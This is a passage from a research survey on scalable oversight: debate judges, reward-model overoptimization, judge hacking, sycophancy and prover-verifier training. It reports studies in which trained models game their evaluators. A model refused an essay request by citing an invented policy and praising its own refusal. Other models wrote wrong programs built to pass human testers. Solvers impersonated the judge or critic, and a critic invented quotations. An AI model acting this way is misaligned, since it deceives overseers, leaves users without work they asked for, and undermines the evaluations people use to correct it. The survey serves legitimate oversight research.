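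Capability again made little difference among model judges. After debates, plain GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B 70.7% of the time, both about the same as people. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.3% when the researchers told it to imitate a particular participant's background and beliefs, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew about the role. The role may have changed how GPT-4o weighed the arguments, since it can't have taught the model any medicine, but the experiment does not show why accuracy rose.

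Carro and colleagues more recently compared people and models as judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Each of the 507 human judges read about one claim concerning a little-known development in science or technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but did not improve after consultancy.

The model judges knew far more at the start, and debate had mixed effects on them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. People gained most, but even after the debate they were much less accurate than either model had been before it. A judge can therefore benefit greatly from debate because it started out badly informed, rather than because it judges well.

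When Carro and colleagues had several similar model judges discuss a case, a lone correct judge was more likely to switch to the wrong answer than a lone incorrect judge was to switch to the right one. This happened even when the correct judge had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. The same argument can therefore succeed or fail depending on which other judges are on the panel, which is another reason to doubt that a judge has one fixed level of resistance to falsehood.

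### Looking for a threshold

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that debate works above some level of judge ability. None of these experiments identifies such a level, because each changed too many things at once or tested too few judges.

| Experiment | What differed between the judges | Why it does not isolate a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks | General capability, access to an article | Four judges, one of them as strong as the debaters |
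| Judges rated by general ability | General capability | Ratings also reflect what the judge already knew |
| Proposer and critic, five pairings | General capability, habit of checking | The debaters and sometimes the task changed with the judge |
| Same transcripts, stronger judge | Model size | Only two sizes |
| Invented worlds | Model size, number of checks | Only two sizes, and the checks were unreliable |
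| COVID-19 claims | Prior beliefs | Ability varied only between two plain model judges |

Elasky and colleagues claim that debate helps once a judge passes a "capabilities threshold", which they say depends on the subject. In their later results on mathematics problems, the gpt-oss judge, which had gained nothing from debate on code, scored 0.746 after debates and 0.682 after consultancy. By that comparison, it appears to be above the threshold for mathematics and below it for code. But it scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposed answer, with no arguments, so whether it passes the threshold for mathematics depends on which baseline the experimenter chooses.

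In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare debate with a procedure in which two AI systems look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. They prove that judges below some level of ability are at least as accurate after this collaboration as after debate, provided both systems have reasonably accurate confidence in their own answers. In their experiments on expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time after collaboration and 49.2% after debate. Collaboration's advantage was clearest when the judge was much weaker than the two systems.

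The theorem doesn't establish where the level is. It also assumes that a more capable judge is never worse at choosing between two disputed answers, which is close to what the experiments are supposed to test. The weak judge does well largely because the two systems often agree and the judge accepts what they agree on. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume cooperative systems and that a dishonest one would be a problem for both procedures.

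An experiment that could find a threshold would give every judge the same transcripts. Each question would appear in several versions, including one where the stronger argument supported the truth and one where it supported the falsehood. This would remove the problem that critics tend to be wrong on hard questions. The debaters would need practice at defending falsehoods, for the reason Irving and Askell gave in 2019.

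The experimenter would then change one kind of competence at a time. They could vary the judge's reasoning ability by giving the same model more or less time to think, and its domain knowledge by letting it read a textbook chapter that covered the subject but not the answer. They could vary its access to evidence by showing it a growing share of the source, and its ability to check claims by giving it a lookup tool with a controlled error rate. At each level, the experimenter would record the truth advantage and the judge's unaided accuracy. If there were a threshold, the arguments would add nothing until the judge reached it, then reliably help.

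An experiment that varies the judge's competences would have to be large. If a judge gets about half of 20 questions right, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. Distinguishing 55% accuracy from guessing with reasonable confidence takes about 800 independent questions at each level of each competence. This is affordable with model judges but very expensive with human judges.

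The result would also hold only for the debaters who wrote the transcripts, so the experimenter would have to repeat the study with stronger debaters to see how far the threshold moved.

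## What happens when models are trained to win approval

In most of the experiments described so far, the judge's verdict had no effect on the next argument. But training a model on approval makes it more likely to repeat whatever the judge accepted before. A judge who does well on ordinary arguments may do much worse on arguments selected to please that judge.

### Sixteen tries at the same judge

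Suppose a judge accepts 60% of true arguments and 5% of false ones. A persuader who gets one try at defending a falsehood will fail 95% of the time. With 16 independent tries, the chance that all fail is 0.95^16, or 44%, so the judge accepts at least one 56% of the time.

The table shows how this judge's truth advantage changes when persuaders on both sides can keep trying until an argument works. The last column is for a more careful judge, who accepts 60% of true arguments and 1% of false ones.

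| Tries | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Truth advantage | Truth advantage, more careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 55 points | 59 points |
| 4 | 97% | 19% | 79 points | 93 points |
| 16 | 100% | 56% | 44 points | 85 points |
| 64 | 100% | 96% | 4 points | 53 points |

A little selection helps true claims, since a judge that rejects a true claim at first will often accept it on the second or third attempt. After that, more attempts help only false claims. The same happens with the more careful judge, but a persuader needs about five times as many attempts to mislead it as much.

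Real tries are not independent. If a judge believes every false argument on 5% of questions and none on the rest, 16 tries are no more likely to fool the judge than one. Training can also be worse than repeated tries, because a model that finds a trick on one question can use it on thousands of others. Selection of this kind made Khan and colleagues' consultants more misleading and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' political persuaders less accurate.

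### True quality rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the real quality of a language model's responses changes as the model learns to score well with a reward model, which is trained to stand in for human raters in RLHF.

Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each one. During optimisation, the scores from the smaller reward model kept rising, while those from the large one rose at first and later fell.

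Two formulas fitted the true score. The first is for best-of-n selection, which Khan and colleagues also used, and the second is for reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − βd)

R = d(α − β log d)

R is the change in the responses' true quality since optimisation began. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those it gave before optimisation. Roughly, α is how much quality each unit of distance would add if the benefit stayed constant, and β is how quickly that benefit falls as d grows.

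The evaluator's size mainly affected β. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every evaluator, but β fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of parameters was multiplied by a given factor. The figures below are invented, with α set to 1, to show the effect of a lower β.

| | Smaller evaluator (β = 0.5) | Larger evaluator (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which true quality peaks | 2.7 | 4.5 |
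| True quality at the peak | 1.36 | 1.79 |
| Distance beyond which the model is worse than at the start | 7.4 | 12.2 |

A larger evaluator therefore allows more optimisation before quality declines, and a higher peak. But quality still eventually falls for any β above zero. A developer without access to the true score would not know when to stop, because the evaluator's score keeps rising after quality starts to fall.

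The size of the model being trained made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its true quality peaked at almost the same distance. This suggests the judge's ability matters more than the capability gap between judge and model. However, Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately. The formulas may not hold for models that can do so.

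Developers can also collect fresh ratings and retrain the evaluator during training. If α and β stay the same in every round, the formula implies that splitting the training into k rounds adds βd log k to the final quality. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows the decline but helps less each time.

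### Later tests of the curve

The rise and fall has held up well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a model directly on preferences, with no separate evaluator. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results too, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the shape. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reference evaluator and learned evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It derived a new law that includes the amount of preference data and explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

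Unlike these two experiments, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used questions with answers that a program could check. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics problems against frozen language-model judges that had no answer key. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, the judges accepted a growing share of the answers, but accuracy never improved by more than 4 percentage points. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less (a correlation of −0.69), as were larger judges within a model family.

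Wang also asked whether the gap in ability between model and judge matters more than the judge's own ability. Two comparisons planned in advance gave evidence against the gap explaining how fast judges were fooled, but 12 combinations of model and judge were too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's ability. Across model families, a judge's size was also a poor predictor of how deeply it was fooled. On Wang's measure of this, judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families levelled off anywhere between 0.37 and 0.85.

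### A better judge and a better trick

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two evaluators with the same error rate on ordinary comparisons are equally hard to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues found a clear exception in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller judges from the Qwen3 family to imitate its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

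On ordinary responses, a 14B judge that did not reason agreed with the reference judge slightly more closely than a 4B judge that did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But models trained against judges that did not reason ended up with nearly perfect scores from those judges and poor scores from the reference judge. With larger judges of this kind, the reference judge's scores peaked higher and declined later, as in 2022, but they still declined in every case. Models trained against reasoning judges scored well with both those judges and the reference judge.

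When the researchers read the responses, they found that this was not a real success. One user had asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The trained model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a marker suggesting that the response was over, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned this exact request. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses, and all of them used the same strategy.

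The reference judge gave these responses high scores, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to describe the trick. A judge that had played no part in the training also gave them high scores. On a public benchmark of creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's responses to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the trained model above several much larger ones. Two other models trained the same way did worse on the benchmark.

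The trick appeared only when the small judges had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning, so they may have picked up its errors as well as its skill. The result also shows a weakness in Gao and colleagues' method, which treats the reference evaluator's score as the truth. Here, that score rose because the reference judge was fooled too. Any reader could see that these responses contained no essay, so the failure had little to do with how hard the question was.

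### People with a few minutes to decide

A trick that fools a language model might be obvious to a person. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval also makes wrong answers more convincing to people. On two tasks, people assessed responses from the same model before and after the training.

The first task used the QuALITY stories. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Then 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

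Training used automatic stand-ins for these people. For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts about such arguments and another trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Task and stand-in | Change in approval | Wrong answers people accepted | Share of all verdicts that were wrong |
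|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed in any of the three rows. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

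The programming result is more worrying for oversight because these evaluators could test the programs themselves. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, which pushed evaluators to rely on tests. Evaluators could catch some errors, but their checks were predictable enough that training produced errors they often missed.

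### What was wrong with the experiment

The story result does not hold as first reported. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories to a fraction of their length. In about 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The language model could therefore learn little except how to sound convincing, because it usually lacked the information to answer correctly and the reward model could not reward it for being right.

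A rerun of the version with the general reward model used a newer language model, the full stories and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the evaluator's score rose with it. With the stories cut again but the other changes kept, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. The missing text therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference.

Wen and colleagues defended the design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique. They said cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people without time to read long documents. The second point is fair for some kinds of oversight, but they had presented their training as standard in the original paper and had not mentioned either choice.

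Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so they have not shown that people were fooled any less than Wen and colleagues reported. They also accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. But their rerun changes the explanation. Training on approval made the model more accurate when both it and the evaluator had the evidence, and more misleading when neither did. Evidence was also missing from the programming task, though to a lesser extent, because roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there.

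### Flattery in systems people use

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants and found that all of them were sycophantic, meaning they tended to agree with what users already believed. In existing data on human preferences, people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. People, and reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one. Optimising responses to score well with such a reward model sometimes made them less truthful.

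Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text seldom dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training did. When the objection named another answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as weakly held ones. The further training included imitating example responses as well as learning from preferences, so the finding doesn't show that training for approval is the only cause of this form of sycophancy.

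Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not measure how people perceive the responses. A model that gives in to a user may leave a false belief uncorrected without strengthening it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic enough for ordinary users to notice. The update finished rolling out on 25 April, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

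OpenAI had several kinds of judge before the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. The experts had noticed something that didn't show up in the users' ratings, though most of their concern was about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

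OpenAI changed several things at once, so this was not a controlled experiment. A thumbs-up also means that someone liked a response, not that it was true. Still, the episode shows that approval can rise in testing while a model gets worse in a way its developer cares about.

### Training for answers that are easy to check

The remedy may be to train the judge as well. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for solving school mathematics problems correctly, not for persuading anyone. Its accuracy rose, but its correct answers became harder to recognise. The solutions were so strange that people with 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes and took longer.

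Kirchner and colleagues then trained a large model, the prover, in two roles against a small one, the verifier. The prover earned rewards for solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, which had to be correct in its helpful role and wrong in its sneaky role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included solutions from the earlier provers, so it learned from the tricks that had worked before.

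Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often, though not as often as solutions from a model rewarded only for correctness. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Verifier size had a large effect on the results. The researchers trained new provers to attack the finished verifiers. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier that used a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Against a verifier that used a thousandth, some attacks still succeeded until the fifth round. A verifier that used a ten-thousandth made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover also failed to become more robust, perhaps because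 the sneaky prover could more easily predict its mistakes. A judge can therefore be too weak for this method, and may also be too similar to the persuader.

Like giving a grader reference answers, this method works only for problems with known answers, because it uses those answers to detect when the verifier has been fooled.

### Training two sides against each other

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate copies of itself about stories the judge could not read. Debate is supposed to work even when the correct answer is unknown, and the reward was the judge's confidence in the debater's side, whether or not that side was true. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, partly because the original sided with a consultant arguing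 without an opponent 72% of the time.

Training the debaters made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate. Training consultants in the same way made them more persuasive, raising their win rate from 36% to 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate. After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. Consultants quoted less, although that trend was barely significant, and almost all the quotes in their second speech repeated those in their first.

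Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The debaters who did best with the original judge did best with GPT-4o too (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, who seem to have learned what worked on one particular judge.

Refutation, the original reason for proposing debate, contributed little. The judge was 68% accurate with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, and 77% with a debate. In this experiment, the judge benefited mostly from hearing both sides, and perhaps from debaters who had learned that unsupported claims lose when an opponent presents evidence.

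A larger experiment from Google DeepMind has since tested debate training without hiding the evidence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw only the solution in one version of the training, and also saw a critique of it in the other. The same model wrote both the solution and the critique, and it earned a reward for the critique when the judge rejected the solution.

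Without a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less as training went on, and the model's accuracy peaked and then declined. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of the model's solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

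| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the right answer | 77.3% |

The improvement at the peak is small, but the lack of a later decline matters more, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. This judge was fooled faster during training, even with a critic. The critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution and using capital letters for emphasis, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply to the critique, accuracy rose nearly to the level of debate with the standard judge. An extra turn of argument can therefore make up for some weakness in the judge, although both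 sides still used tricks to win.

Debate did not protect even the standard judge by default. When critiques could be any length, the critic wrote much longer ones and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to impose limits of 50 to 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction, debate training will normally end with the debaters exploiting the judge. They report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy improved while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to easier problems and to the restrictions Wells and colleagues placed on the solver.

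One of their tests suggests that training a model to win approval can make it more accurate when correct answers are the easiest way to win that approval. They instructed the solver to give wrong answers, then trained it as before. It soon stopped following the instruction, because right answers won more approval, and reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver that was never given the instruction. With the weakened judge and no critic, this improvement was temporary, and the solver later learned to exploit the judge.

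Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic with access to the right answers. It learned to mark solutions accurately as correct or incorrect when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent.
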